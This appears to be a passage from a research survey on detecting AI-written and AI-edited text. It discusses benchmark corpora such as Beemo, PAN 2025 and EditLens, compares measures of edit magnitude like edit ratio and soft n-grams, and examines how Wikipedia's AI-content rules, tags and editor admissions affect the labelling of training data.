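Even DACTYL probably contains superficial clues. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (Thorat, 2026) reports that BERT-tiny, which has only about four million parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on DACTYL's test set. Thorat suspects that such a small model is relying on accidental patterns left by how the data was assembled. He also trained small classifiers on one corpus at a time and tested them on others. The one trained on DetectRL scored 0.98 on DetectRL but 0.70 on an enlarged DACTYL. The one trained on the English part of LLMTrace scored 0.96 on its own corpus and at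 least 0.84 on the other four. LLMTrace has more kinds of prompt than DetectRL, but also more models and genres, so the experiment can't show which of these helped.

The corpus in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) crosses six prompting strategies with seven models and four genres, so researchers can vary one factor while holding the other two fixed.

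**AI text that people revise.** Many people start with a chatbot's answer and fix it. *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) starts with 2,187 prompts that already had human answers. One of ten open models answered each prompt, and professional editors, paid about $20 an hour, then corrected the facts and improved the style. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each revised the same AI answers with three different prompts, so every item has nine versions: the human answer, the AI answer, the editor's revision and six model revisions.

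The editors were asked to change 20% to 40% of each text but changed about 70% on average, and several said it was easier to rewrite a section than to repair it. Two of the three prompts gave the models the same range, and they also exceeded it, averaging about 60% for GPT-4o and 80% for Llama across all three prompts. Labelling a text "30%" because that was the amount of editing requested will therefore often be badly wrong, and the amount has to be measured by comparing the original and edited texts.

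Beemo's model-revised texts are also much shorter than the AI answers they started from. In open-ended writing, the AI answers average 306 tokens and vary widely in length, while the revisions by either model average about 116 and vary much less. The figures for rewriting tasks are similar. Artemova and colleagues attribute this to a tendency of the models to shorten text, but a limit on output length seems at least as likely, since it would explain why texts of such different lengths all end up about the same size. Some of the measured "editing" would then be missing text, and a classifier could recognise the models' revisions by their length.

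Beemo's editors could skip an answer that needed no changes or was too poor to save, and Artemova and colleagues discarded the skipped answers. Beemo therefore covers AI text of middling quality, and it can't show what happens when a person makes two small changes to a good answer.

*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition of PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text analysis. It included a task with six categories of collaboration between people and models. The organisers assembled more than 500,000 texts, mostly from existing corpora, and ranked 22 submissions. In this task, "humanised" text is AI text that a model rewrote to make it seem more human.

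| How the text came about | Training texts | Share the winning system classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 75,270 | 62.7% |
| Human-written, then model-polished | 95,398 | 85.2% |
| Model-written, then humanised by a model | 91,232 | 68.2% |
| Human beginning, model continuation | 10,740 | 73.5% |
| Human and model passages mixed throughout | 14,910 | 94.8% |
| Model-written, then human-edited | 1,368 | 2.4% |

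The winning system's macro-F1 was 0.65, against 0.48 for the organisers' baseline. The winning system misclassified a third of the human-written texts as polished. No team correctly classified even 10% of the AI texts that people had edited.

Bevendorff and colleagues attribute part of that failure to the small number of training examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because the deeply mixed category also had few examples and was the easiest to classify. But all 12,500 of its test texts came from one component corpus, so features of that corpus may have contributed to the high score. Sorting texts into these categories also requires information that a finished text may not contain. A model produces the final wording of both a polished human draft and a humanised AI draft, so it may be impossible to tell from the wording whether a human or a model wrote the first draft.

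### How old the models are

Corpora soon fall behind the models people use. By late 2026, people could write with Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon, but no corpus in the table below includes text from either. GEN is Shan and colleagues' corpus, and *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* lists its contents. DACTYLv2 is Thorat's July 2026 extension of DACTYL.

| Corpus | Generators and editors | Newest model dates from | Genres | Languages | Kinds of edit |
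|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beemo, 2024 | Ten open models; GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 as editors | July 2024 | Open-ended writing, rewriting, summaries, two kinds of question answering | English | Experts and models revise AI text |
| DACTYL, 2025 | Eleven, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Tweets, reviews, abstracts, news, essays, stories | English | None |
| PAN 2025, collaboration task | Dozens, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | Mainly essays, peer reviews, news and abstracts | Mainly English | Polishing, humanising, continuation, mixing, human edits |
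| LLMTrace, 2025 | 38 for whole texts, 31 for marked passages, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 | Spring 2025 | Nine, from poetry to abstracts | English, Russian | Shortening, expansion, gap-filling, continuation, human edits |
| EditLens, 2025 | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash; Llama 3.3 held out | May 2025 | Reviews, stories, news, educational pages; email held out | English | Nine kinds, in one pass |
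| GEN, 2026 | Eight open models, three of them also editors | August 2025 | Abstracts, Reddit posts, stories, how-to guides, Wikipedia | English | Edits in three ranges of edit ratio |
| DACTYLv2, 2026 | Eight, including GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 | Early 2026 | Blogs, web and Medium articles, film scripts, economics abstracts, reviews | English | Restyled film scripts only |

DACTYLv2 is by far the most current corpus, with about 74,000 AI texts and 398,000 human ones. Thorat gave each model a human example, as in the first DACTYL. For blogs and articles he also used mirrors, where a small model guessed what prompt might have produced the human text. The corpus is of little help with LLM edits, because the only human drafts that models reworked are about 1,900 film script excerpts. The models rewrote these in the style of another script, and the results are labelled as AI. The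 corpora in the table with ordinary edits of human drafts all use models from 2025 or earlier.

Some papers use models that are already old when the paper is published. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* came out in November 2026 with text from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which were released in May 2024 and May 2025. It has a useful design with three prompts. The first permits only light changes sentence by sentence, the second permits freer rewriting, and the third gives the model only a short opening to continue. *DeBERTa-Sentinel*, from August 2026, uses paraphrases by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023, alongside others by Llama and Claude models.

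Testing a detector only on text from older models can overstate how well it works. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) generated 100,000 scientific texts with GPT-3.5 Turbo and another 100,000 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is about two years newer. At the same threshold, its best detector caught all of the GPT-3.5 Turbo texts and 93% of the Gemini texts, but it also wrongly flagged 24% of the human paragraphs. The comparison covers only one model from each of two companies, so it is weak evidence that newer models' text is harder to detect.

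Price doesn't seem to justify the delay. If current models cost ten times as much as the ones Thai and colleagues used, a corpus the size of EditLens would still cost about $5,000. Habit and the wish to compare results with earlier papers are probably bigger reasons. Companies also withdraw old models, and then nobody can make matching samples for a new genre. This is a fair reason to prefer open models, even when fewer people write with them.

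*Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) announced another round of the detection task, but according to Thorat, systems only had to label each text as human or AI, with no categories for collaboration.

### What scripted prompts leave out

A script sends a draft and an instruction to a model and saves the answer, but people seldom stop after one edit. The hotel guest might ask the model to make the review sound better, dislike the phrase "compact yet spotless room", ask for plainer wording and then retype the line about the late train, which the model had dropped. The final review is the result of the guest's draft, two model edits and one manual edit, and no single prompt in a list of 303 would produce it.

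Thai and colleagues concentrate on one pass by one model. As a check, they applied five AI edits in a row to human texts, and their detector's average score rose after each one. Bao and colleagues found the same pattern with their own measure. They also found that the measured amount of AI editing falls when people edit AI text and hardly changes when people edit each other's text. These results are encouraging, but in a chain of five scripted edits, nobody reads the text between edits and decides what to ask for next.

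PAN's organisers collected a small set that comes closer to real use. They took 378 pieces of their own writing, such as emails, rebuttals to reviewers and application letters, had GPT-4o polish them, and then edited the polished versions until they were fit to send. Counting all versions, the set has 1,115 texts. Every system in the competition classified fewer than 48% of them correctly. The winning system classified 40% correctly, compared with 97% on a set of scripted edits to peer reviews. Many of these genres were also missing from the training data, so the extra round of human editing can't account for all of the difference. The six categories also fit poorly, since none of them describes a draft that a person writes, a model polishes and the person then edits.

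Writing assistants often propose changes one at a time, and the writer can accept some and reject others. Ten independent suggestions allow 1,024 possible finished texts, but a scripted corpus includes only the draft with no changes and the draft with all ten. Writers are likely to accept a corrected verb and reject a sentence that doesn't sound like them, which may remove the wording that a detector would have flagged.

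CoAuthor, one of the collections in PAN's training data, records how writers responded to AI suggestions. Paid writers composed 1,447 stories and essays with GPT-3 and could ask for a suggested sentence at any point, then accept, change or reject it. Tolstykh and colleagues consider its many tiny edits a source of noise that makes systematic testing harder. Their concern about testing is reasonable, but this kind of writing consists of tiny edits. The larger drawback is that the model predates ChatGPT and suggested the next sentence, whereas current assistants can rewrite the whole page.

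**System prompts in commercial tools.** Corpus makers usually reach a model through its programming interface and write all the instructions themselves. A commercial writing tool adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. These instructions might be to keep the writer's voice, avoid certain words or change as little as possible. The same model can therefore respond quite differently to "improve this" in the tool than through the programming interface.

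The most direct way to sample such edits is to use the tool as a customer would. Thai and colleagues collected their Grammarly samples by running 197 human texts through its web page by hand. This is slow, and the company can change the model or the hidden instructions at any time without telling anyone, after which the samples no longer represent the current product.

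## How the amount and place of editing are measured

Developers who have both a human draft and a model's version of it can compare the two to measure how much changed and mark where. This is fairly simple if the text has separate human and AI passages, but much harder if a model reworked every sentence.

### Texts with and without boundaries

If a hotel guest writes two sentences and a chatbot adds a third, the text has a clear boundary between the human and AI writing. Thai and colleagues call such texts heterogeneous, and a detector for them has to find the boundaries.

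*Segmenting Human-LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (2026) uses a statistical method for finding where a series of measurements moves to a new level. If a detector gives six sentences in a row scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, there is probably a boundary between human and AI text after the third. Real text is harder to divide because the scores are noisier (a person can write one stiff sentence in a lively paragraph) and the number of boundaries is unknown. *LA-CPD* (2026), a later method, finds the best division of the text for each possible number of boundaries, then chooses among these divisions with a criterion that penalises extra boundaries. *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human--LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) works with single tokens, which helps when AI text starts or stops mid-sentence.

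When an LLM has rewritten a passage, labelling each word as human or AI makes little sense. In one example, a hotel guest wrote "let us leave our bags till four", and the polished review has "the receptionist kindly stored our luggage until four". The model chose the word "luggage", but the guest had already mentioned bags. "Four" is in both versions, but the model wrote a new sentence around it. Labelling all these words as AI ignores what the guest contributed, while labelling only the new words as AI makes the labels depend on which words the model happened to reuse.

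Thai and colleagues call this kind of text homogeneous. They point out that a paragraph would still have mixed authorship if a model replaced every word with a synonym, so they give each text an edit magnitude instead of labelling its words.

### Three measures of an edit

The simplest measure is the edit ratio, which Shan and colleagues use for their corpus:

edit ratio = d ÷ max(m, n)

Here d is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the source text into the edited text (its Levenshtein distance), and m and n are the lengths of the two texts in words.

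One sentence of the guest's review reads "Room was small but clean and the lady at the desk let us leave our bags till four, which saved the day because our train was late." After light correction it reads "The room was small but clean, and the lady at the desk let us leave our bags until four, which helped a lot because our train was late." The model inserted "The", changed "till" to "until", and replaced the three words "saved the day" with "helped a lot". That makes five changes, and the longer version has 28 words, so the edit ratio is 5/28, or 0.18.

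This count ignores capitals and punctuation. If a program treats "Room" and "room" as different words, and does the same for "clean" with and without a comma, it will count seven changes and the edit ratio will be 0.25. Edit ratios from two corpora are comparable only if both teams split the text into words the same way.

As in Beemo, the amount of editing requested is a poor predictor of the amount measured. Shan and colleagues used each of their editing prompts with targets of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 12% of the 273,420 edited texts had a measured edit ratio of 40% or less, and more than half were between 60% and 80%.

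The second measure compares meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a text, and training makes the lists similar for texts with similar meanings. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the cosine distance depends on the angle between two arrows:

cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here u and v are the embeddings of the source text and the edited text, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |u| and |v| are their lengths as vectors. For example, if the embeddings were (3, 4) and (4, 3), u · v would be 24 and both lengths would be 5, so the distance would be 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. Thai and colleagues use the embedding model Linq-Embed-Mistral, which produces 4,096 numbers for each text.

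Their other measure, soft n-grams, works on short phrases. A program lists all the phrases within a chosen range of lengths in both texts, including overlapping ones, and computes an embedding for each. It then counts how many phrases in the edited text have a close match anywhere in the source text:

soft n-grams magnitude = 1 − (phrases in the edited text with a close match ÷ all phrases in the edited text)

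If 150 of 200 phrases have a match, the magnitude is 0.25. The developer decides how similar two phrases must be to count as a match. If only identical phrases count, the magnitude becomes an ordinary measure of word overlap. A looser setting lets "a small room" match "a little room".

### Where the measures disagree

The three measures can give very different results for the same edit. Two of the examples below come from *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of writing assistants that suggest text as a person types. The edit ratios are exact, but the other two columns give only the likely result, because their values depend on the embedding model.

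| Change | Source text | Edited text | Edit ratio | Soft n-grams | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | These results suggest that the model improves performance only under low-noise conditions | These results suggest that the model improves performance | 0.33 | Zero | Depends on what the model cut |
| Synonyms | The room was small but clean | The chamber was tiny yet spotless | 0.67 | Low, if near-synonyms count as matches | Low |
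| Reordering | The room was clean. Breakfast was cold. | Breakfast was cold. The room was clean. | 0.86 | Low | Low |
| One changed fact | The experiment was conducted at 298 K under standard atmospheric pressure | The experiment was conducted at 273 K under standard atmospheric pressure | 0.09 | Low | Low |

Soft n-grams doesn't measure deletion because it covers only the phrases that remain. Thai and colleagues acknowledge this. It suits their purpose in one respect, since a text that a model has only shortened still consists of the writer's own words. But a cut can change what a text claims. In the table, the shorter sentence omits the longer one's restriction of the result to low-noise conditions.

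*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) measures the share of the original's tokens that are missing after polishing, so it counts every deletion but no additions. Soft n-grams have the opposite gap. If a model leaves a draft untouched and appends three paragraphs, the share of missing tokens is zero, while the soft n-grams score could be high.

Edit ratio exaggerates reordering. It counts only insertions, deletions and substitutions, so a moved sentence is treated as deleted from one place and inserted in another, and each moved word can count twice. Moving a 20-word sentence from the beginning of a 200-word text to the end gives an edit ratio of about 0.2, even though every word is still the writer's.

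These disagreements also appear in real data. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* plots several measures for a sample of texts from the EditLens test set. The word-based measures are spread fairly evenly from small edits to large ones, but semantic similarity is mostly high. Many of the models' edits evidently replaced a lot of words but kept the subject and much of the meaning.

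None of the three measures handles a changed fact well. In a 300-word text, replacing 298 with 273 gives an edit ratio of 0.003. Fang and colleagues describe similar failures with other common measures. Word overlap hardly distinguishes "competitive performance" from "state-of-the-art performance", and a measure based on embeddings can give a high similarity to two sentences in which cause and effect are swapped.

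One paper proposes a measure that gives more weight to edits that take more thought, such as correcting a fact. In logs of people revising AI suggestions, the rank correlation with time spent on the edit was 0.79 for this measure and 0.68 for ordinary character-level edit distance. This is good evidence about the effort of repairing AI text. It's less relevant to a detector, which has only the finished text and usually can't tell that a fact, such as a temperature, has been changed. Still, the result means that a model may have changed the content even when the edit magnitude is low.

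### A check against people's judgement

Thai and colleagues tested whether their two measures match people's judgments. They took 100 human texts of 50 to 300 words and had models edit each one until there were two versions within 15 words of the original's length. Three annotators who read a lot of AI text saw the original beside both versions and chose the one with more AI edits, or called it a tie. Each annotator made all 100 comparisons, which took about six hours.

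The team then treated each measure as a fourth annotator and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Excluding ties, alpha was 0.67 for cosine distance (standard error 0.06) and 0.66 for soft n-grams (standard error 0.05). If annotators are equally likely to choose either version, an alpha of 0.67 means that two annotators agree on about 83% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance.

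Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommended a value of at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative ones. The result here, 0.67, is at that minimum. It also combines the three people's agreement with each other and their agreement with the editing measure, so their agreement with the measure alone could be higher or lower than 0.67.

This level of agreement is high enough to use either measure to rank many edits in a training set, where occasional mistakes partly cancel out, but too low to settle which of two particular texts a model changed more. The comparisons also leave out the edits on which the measures disagree most, such as those that halve or double a text's length, because both versions had to be about as long as the original. Both versions also always came from the same draft, so the study doesn't show that a magnitude of 0.1 means the same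 amount of editing in a short story as in a news report.

To turn these measures into labels, the team looked through examples and chose a minimum of 0.03 for cosine distance and 0.06 for soft n-grams. An edited text below the minimum gets the same label as human writing. Whether a light correction should count as AI use is a separate question about rules.

For the upper limits, they looked for the values that best separated the most heavily edited texts from the synthetic mirrors. These were 0.15 and 0.72, and anything above them gets the same label as AI-generated text. Between the limits, they rescale the magnitude:

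label = (magnitude − lower limit) ÷ (upper limit − lower limit)

A cosine distance of 0.09 is halfway between 0.03 and 0.15, so the text gets a label of 0.5.

The annotators weren't asked whether an edit was too small to matter, so their judgements don't support these particular limits. The limits for cosine distance also have to be chosen again for each embedding model, because different models give different distances for the same pairs of texts. With soft n-grams, a text that an LLM has only shortened always counts as human-written, however much the LLM removed.

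### Predicting the edit magnitude without the source text

A teacher who receives an essay doesn't have the pupil's first draft, so the detector has to estimate the edit magnitude from the essay alone. During training, a program calculates the label for each edited text by comparing it with its source text. The detector gets only the edited text and the label, and learns which features of wording tend to go with high labels.

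A detector that sees only the final text can't work out what the original said, so the best it can do is predict the average label of similar texts. If half of the training texts with a certain style were labelled 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, even though none of them had that label. The score is therefore an estimate that depends on the mix of edits in the training corpus. A person whose own writing resembles an LLM-polished draft can get a high score without having used a model.

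Thai and colleagues tried two ways of training. One was to predict the label directly. The other was to divide the scale into four, five or six buckets and have the detector give a probability for each. The score is then the average of the buckets' midpoints, weighted by those probabilities. With four equal buckets between 0 and 1, the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Probabilities of 10%, 60%, 20% and 10% give a score of 0.45. (The published scores run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so the team must also stretch the result to fill the scale.)

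Four buckets worked best. With cosine distance as the measure, the 24-billion-parameter detector had a macro-F1 of 90.4% on the three classes, against 86.1% when it predicted the label directly. With soft n-grams, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.8%, almost the same as the largest model's 89.9%, and a 3-billion-parameter model scored 86.1%.

The best competitor to EditLens, GPTZero, had a macro-F1 of 72.7%, and an F1 of only 50.9% on AI-edited text. Part of the gap between the two detectors probably comes from the labels, because EditLens was trained on the same kinds of edits as those in the test set, labelled in the same way, whereas GPTZero's makers used their own definition of mixed text.

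The macro-F1 of the largest version of the EditLens detector fell moderately, from 0.904 to 0.866 on the unseen Enron emails and to 0.850 on texts from the unseen Llama model. Bao and colleagues tested a much smaller released version, based on RoBERTa-large, and its macro-F1 was 0.881 on the ordinary test set but only 0.674 on the emails. The large version's results are therefore not a reliable guide to the small one's performance.

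**Does the score follow the amount of editing?** APT-Eval (Saha and Feizi, 2025) contains human texts that models polished to different degrees. On these texts, the EditLens score had a correlation of 0.80 with edit distance and −0.61 with semantic similarity, compared with 0.62 and −0.49 for Pangram's older detector, which gave most texts scores close to 0 or 1. The EditLens score follows changes of wording more closely than changes of meaning. A likely reason is that the finished text shows the words that models use often, but detecting a change of meaning requires the draft.

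To check that the detector wasn't just responding to edits of any kind, Thai and colleagues had models edit 412 texts that were already AI-generated. One edit raised the average score of human texts by 0.38 and lowered that of AI-generated texts by 0.05. This test is weakened by the fact that AI-generated texts start near the top of the scale and have little room to rise. The texts in Beemo that professional editors had revised are more informative, because their scores should fall. The score fell in 88.9% of them, by 0.33 on average.

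Of Grammarly's nine edits, "Fix any mistakes" had the lowest detector scores and the lowest values on both measures calculated from the source texts. The high scores for "Summarize this" suggest that Grammarly's summaries mostly use new wording, since a summary made only by cutting text from the source would have a low magnitude under soft n-grams.

**A test by another team.** Shan and colleagues ran the released 3-billion-parameter version of EditLens on their own edited texts, with two thresholds that divided its scores into three classes. Every text in this table is AI-edited, and each column covers one range of edit ratios:

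| Detector's classification | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 58.0% | 14.4% | 4.8% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| AI-edited | 42.0% | 82.8% | 77.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% |
| AI-generated | 0.1% | 2.8% | 17.5% | 38.6% | 47.0% |

EditLens's score clearly rises with the amount of editing, even on texts from another team. But the detector classified most of the lightest edits as human-written, including 41.7% of all grammar corrections. Some of these may fall below EditLens's minimum edit magnitude, in which case they aren't mistakes by its standard. It classified nearly half of the heaviest edits as AI-generated, which also fits its training labels.

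The results also varied with the editing model. All three models edited the same drafts with the same prompts, but the detector classified 40.4% of Llama's edits as AI-generated and only 11.5% of those by GPT-OSS 120B. Llama may have rewritten the drafts more heavily. Or the score may partly measure how recognisable a model's style is, in which case two texts edited by the same amount can get quite different scores.

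### Marking the edited words

A single score doesn't show which sentences a model changed. MixDetect (Bao et al., September 2026) returns to labelling individual words, but it labels what happened to each word instead of who wrote it. It therefore doesn't have to divide credit for the word "luggage" between the guest and the model.

To make the labels, a program first lines up the edited text with its source text. It labels runs of words that are identical in both as kept. Between these runs, it pairs the remaining words by the similarity of their embeddings, which here represent each word in its context. Each word can have only one partner, and the pairs must stay in the same order in both texts. The program chooses the valid pairing with the highest total similarity.

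A word in the edited text that is paired with a different word in the source counts as substituted, and its intensity is 1 minus the similarity of the two words. An unpaired word in the edited text counts as inserted and has an intensity of 1. Unpaired source words count as deleted and get no label because they do not appear in the edited text.

In the corrected hotel sentence, "The" is inserted, and "until", "helped", "a" and "lot" are substituted. Suppose the four substitutions have intensities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7. With the insertion, the intensities add up to 2.5. Bao and colleagues summarise such a text with three numbers:

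S = Q × M

The scope, Q, is the share of words that the model edited, here 5/28, or 0.18. The intensity, M, is the average over those edited words, here 2.5/5, or 0.5. Their product, S, is the overall edit magnitude, here 0.09. S is 0.2 if a model changes 80% of a text's words with an intensity of 0.25, and also if it changes 25% of them with an intensity of 0.8. A writer might care about the difference, since the first edit could be a general tidying and the second could be one rewritten paragraph.

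The detector needs only the edited text. For each word, it predicts the probability that a model edited it and how strong the edit was. The main version was trained on the human-written and AI-edited texts in the EditLens corpus. Another version was also trained on the AI-generated texts, in which every word is labelled as an insertion. That version is better at sorting texts into three classes, with a macro-F1 of 0.865 on the Enron emails and 0.893 on the Llama texts.

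When the prompts in APT-Eval asked for more polishing, the predicted scope rose steadily and the intensity stayed fairly stable, so the models had apparently changed more words without changing each one more drastically. Among the Grammarly edits, the instructions "Make it more detailed" and "Make it more descriptive" raised the scope most, while "Paraphrase it" had a relatively large effect on intensity.

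The detector responds much less to human edits than to a model's. In 86 sets of essays, the average S was 0.011 both before and after people revised their drafts, and 0.594 after a model edited them.

The detector's AUROC for finding edited words was 0.885, but this figure pools the words from all the test texts. A detector could score well by rating every word in a heavily edited text highly, without finding any particular change. A stricter test ranks the words within each text separately. On this test, average precision, which is high when edited words are near the top of the ranking, was 0.679 out of a possible 1. The intensity predictions were even less accurate. For substituted words, their rank correlation with the intensities from the alignment was only 0.38.

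All these figures measure agreement with the alignment procedure, since nobody marked the edited words by hand. The procedure can mislabel what the model did, and a detector that reproduced the labels perfectly would repeat its mistakes. Because pairs must stay in order, a sentence that the model moved can count as newly inserted, although the person wrote every word of it. A sentence from which the model only removed words can have no words labelled as edited.

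LAMP, a collection of AI-generated passages that professional writers revised, has human-marked regions that can be used to check the detector's word scores. After the revision, the average word score fell by 0.309 inside the revised regions, so the detector did respond to the edits there. But the average also fell by 0.106 in text that the writers had left alone. The detector scores each word in context, so a change in one sentence can alter the scores in neighbouring sentences. A highlighted word is therefore a reason to look at the passage around it, but only weak evidence that a model changed that word.

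## Labels for edits whose origin nobody recorded

Developers who script their edits know which texts a model changed because they sent the prompts. When people use a chatbot in their own work, usually nobody records which texts it changed, so anyone adding those texts to a labelled corpus has to infer the labels. Wikipedia is a good place to study this problem because it keeps every revision of every article with its date and author.

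Anyone can view a diff, which compares two revisions of a Wikipedia article and shows exactly what an edit changed. A developer can use it to calculate the edit ratio, but it doesn't show where the new words came from. An editor who adds a paragraph about a railway station may have written it, asked a chatbot for it, or had a chatbot polish a rough draft. The diff can look the same in all three cases, and in the last one the rough draft never reached Wikipedia. Benchmarks such as *TSM-Bench* (2026) and *WETBench* (2025) avoid the problem by scripting typical Wikipedia edits.

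### What the rules leave unmarked

Volunteers on the English Wikipedia accepted a rule against AI text on 20 March 2026, as 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The guideline, *Writing articles with large language models*, prohibits using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest corrections to their own writing, and adopt some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

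The first exception in Wikipedia's guideline doesn't specify how large an edit can be. *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (Boing Boing, 2026) quotes a version that allows "basic copyedits", while another version allows "refinements".

Volunteers looking for breaches of the rule have no reason to mark a permitted edit. A recent article without a warning can therefore contain AI-edited or machine-translated sentences, so a developer can't assume that it is human-written.

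The most blatant cases are also hard to collect. Since August 2025, editors have been able to nominate unreviewed LLM-generated pages for speedy deletion, and only administrators can read deleted pages. Anyone else who builds a corpus later will miss these pages unless somebody saved a copy.

### Traces in the text

Some edits contain direct evidence of chatbot use. Wikipedia's volunteer-maintained guide to signs of AI writing gives many real examples. People have pasted in a chatbot's offer to help with formatting, a remark that its last knowledge update was in January 2022, and a letter with the blank "[Entertainer's Name]" still in it. Other edits have broken markup, because chatbots usually mark headings with hash signs and Wikipedia uses equals signs. ChatGPT has also left codes such as "turn0search0" where its own interface showed a link, a fault that editors first noticed in February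 2025.

Such traces catch people who paste without reading, but not those who tidy the text first. They are also more common with some products than others. ChatGPT may add a tag with its name to the web links it supplies, which Gemini and Claude do less often, so a corpus collected by searching for these tags would contain mostly ChatGPT's work. The tag shows that ChatGPT supplied the link, but not that it wrote the text, because some editors use a chatbot only to find a source for a sentence that was already in the article.

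Some apparent traces of LLM use have other causes. From 2018 to 2023, a flaw in Wikipedia's visual editor led many people to insert irrelevant medical references by accident. For example, a list of Disney television films cited a paper about rat livers. A developer who treated every irrelevant citation as evidence of LLM use would mislabel these edits.

Since December 2025, an automatic filter has logged edits that may contain AI text, which makes candidates easier to find. Developers who train on these edits should first remove the leftover phrases and codes. Even then, the examples come from careless users, so they will probably include many whole passages written by a chatbot and few human drafts with light corrections.

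### Tags and admissions

Wikipedia volunteers who suspect that an article contains AI text can put a warning on it, which adds the article to a public category. The Finnish Wikipedia has a similar category, listed on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's software developers plan their work.

The warning applies to the whole article, which may contain twenty years of human writing and one AI paragraph. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* therefore asks volunteers to find the diff that introduced the suspicious text and link to it. With that link, a developer can label the edit alone. Labelling the whole article as AI would mislabel a lot of human writing.

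The guide also tells volunteers to check the date, because text with supposed signs of AI turns out "startlingly often" to be older than 2023. These old passages would make good test material because they are almost certainly human-written, but experienced volunteers might have taken them for AI.

Volunteers tag text that fits their idea of AI writing, on pages they happen to read or find by searching for typical phrases, which differ by period. Light LLM polishing rarely produces those phrases, and obscure pages get few readers, so the absence of a tag is weak evidence of how someone wrote a text.

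An editor's admission of AI use is usually good evidence, since people have little reason to confess to something they didn't do. But few editors admit it. *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement* (Bayer, 2026) describes a paper by Ahamed, Wang and Matthews, who argue that Wikipedia editors underreport their AI tools and often have an incentive to hide them, because other editors would hold them responsible for the tools' mistakes. They propose a checklist in the editing form that would record the kind and degree of AI help with each revision. If editors filled it in honestly, it would even identify paragraphs that AI had polished. But the paper's account of the community's views seems to predate the March rule, and editors now have more to lose by reporting heavy AI use.

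Admissions that mention only Grammarly are too vague to use as labels. They are common among students who write for Wikipedia in courses run by Wiki Education, an American non-profit. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026), Wiki Education notes that Grammarly's smallest corrections never trigger Pangram's detector, but that text from Grammarly's more advanced features does.

A trial can avoid these problems by deciding in advance who uses AI. Bayer also reports on a trial in which 36 Brazilian students edited Wikipedia in two groups, only one of which had ChatGPT's help. The labels came from the group assignments, so they didn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. But they record only who had ChatGPT, not how much of its wording each student kept, and the 30 texts that reviewers assessed are far too few for training.

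### An editor's other edits

An edit without traces may still look suspicious next to the same person's other work. The writing may suddenly become flawless, or an editor who always used British spelling may switch to American.

Wikipedia uses this kind of evidence in its clean-up procedure. Under the 2026 guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, volunteers can remove a series of edits without reviewing each one if the editor has a history of AI use. The editor must also be blocked for AI use, be inactive, have admitted the AI use and agreed to the clean-up, or be the subject of a consensus among other editors. The edits must match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely AI-generated. The guideline treats text from before 30 November 2022 as very unlikely to be AI-generated.

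Labelling all of an editor's edits from a suspicious period as AI catches chatbot edits that the editor cleaned up before saving. It misses people who use a chatbot once and those who start again under a new name. It also mislabels some human writing. If an editor made 200 edits in the period and used a chatbot for 150 of them, a quarter of the labels are wrong. An encyclopedia can tolerate that because anyone can restore a passage after checking its sources, but a developer who wants clean training data has no similar way to correct the errors.

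An editor who restores a passage takes responsibility for its accuracy but may leave most of the chatbot's wording in place, so restoring the passage doesn't make it human-written.

An editor's work from before ChatGPT gives developers something most corpora lack, which is human-written text by the same person who made the later edits, often on similar subjects. A classifier therefore can't separate the earlier work from the later work just by recognising different authors. All of one editor's work should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier may recognise the person's habits in the test set, which is a form of leakage.

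### Wiki Education's review

A detector can check far more edits than volunteers can. Wiki Education ran all 3,078 new articles from its courses since 2022 through the detector Pangram, which flagged 178 (5.8%), none of them from before ChatGPT's release. About half of the organisation's staff then spent a month in summer 2025 checking the flagged articles.

More than two thirds of the flagged articles failed verification because a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant source that didn't contain the information. The staff had expected invented sources but found them in only 7% of the articles.

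As with GPTZero and the older admissions essays, the absence of flags on older articles is good evidence of a low false positive rate on this kind of writing. How low a rate it supports depends on the number of older articles, which Wiki Education doesn't state. With no flags among 300 articles, the true rate could still be about 1%, and with none among 3,000, about 0.1%.

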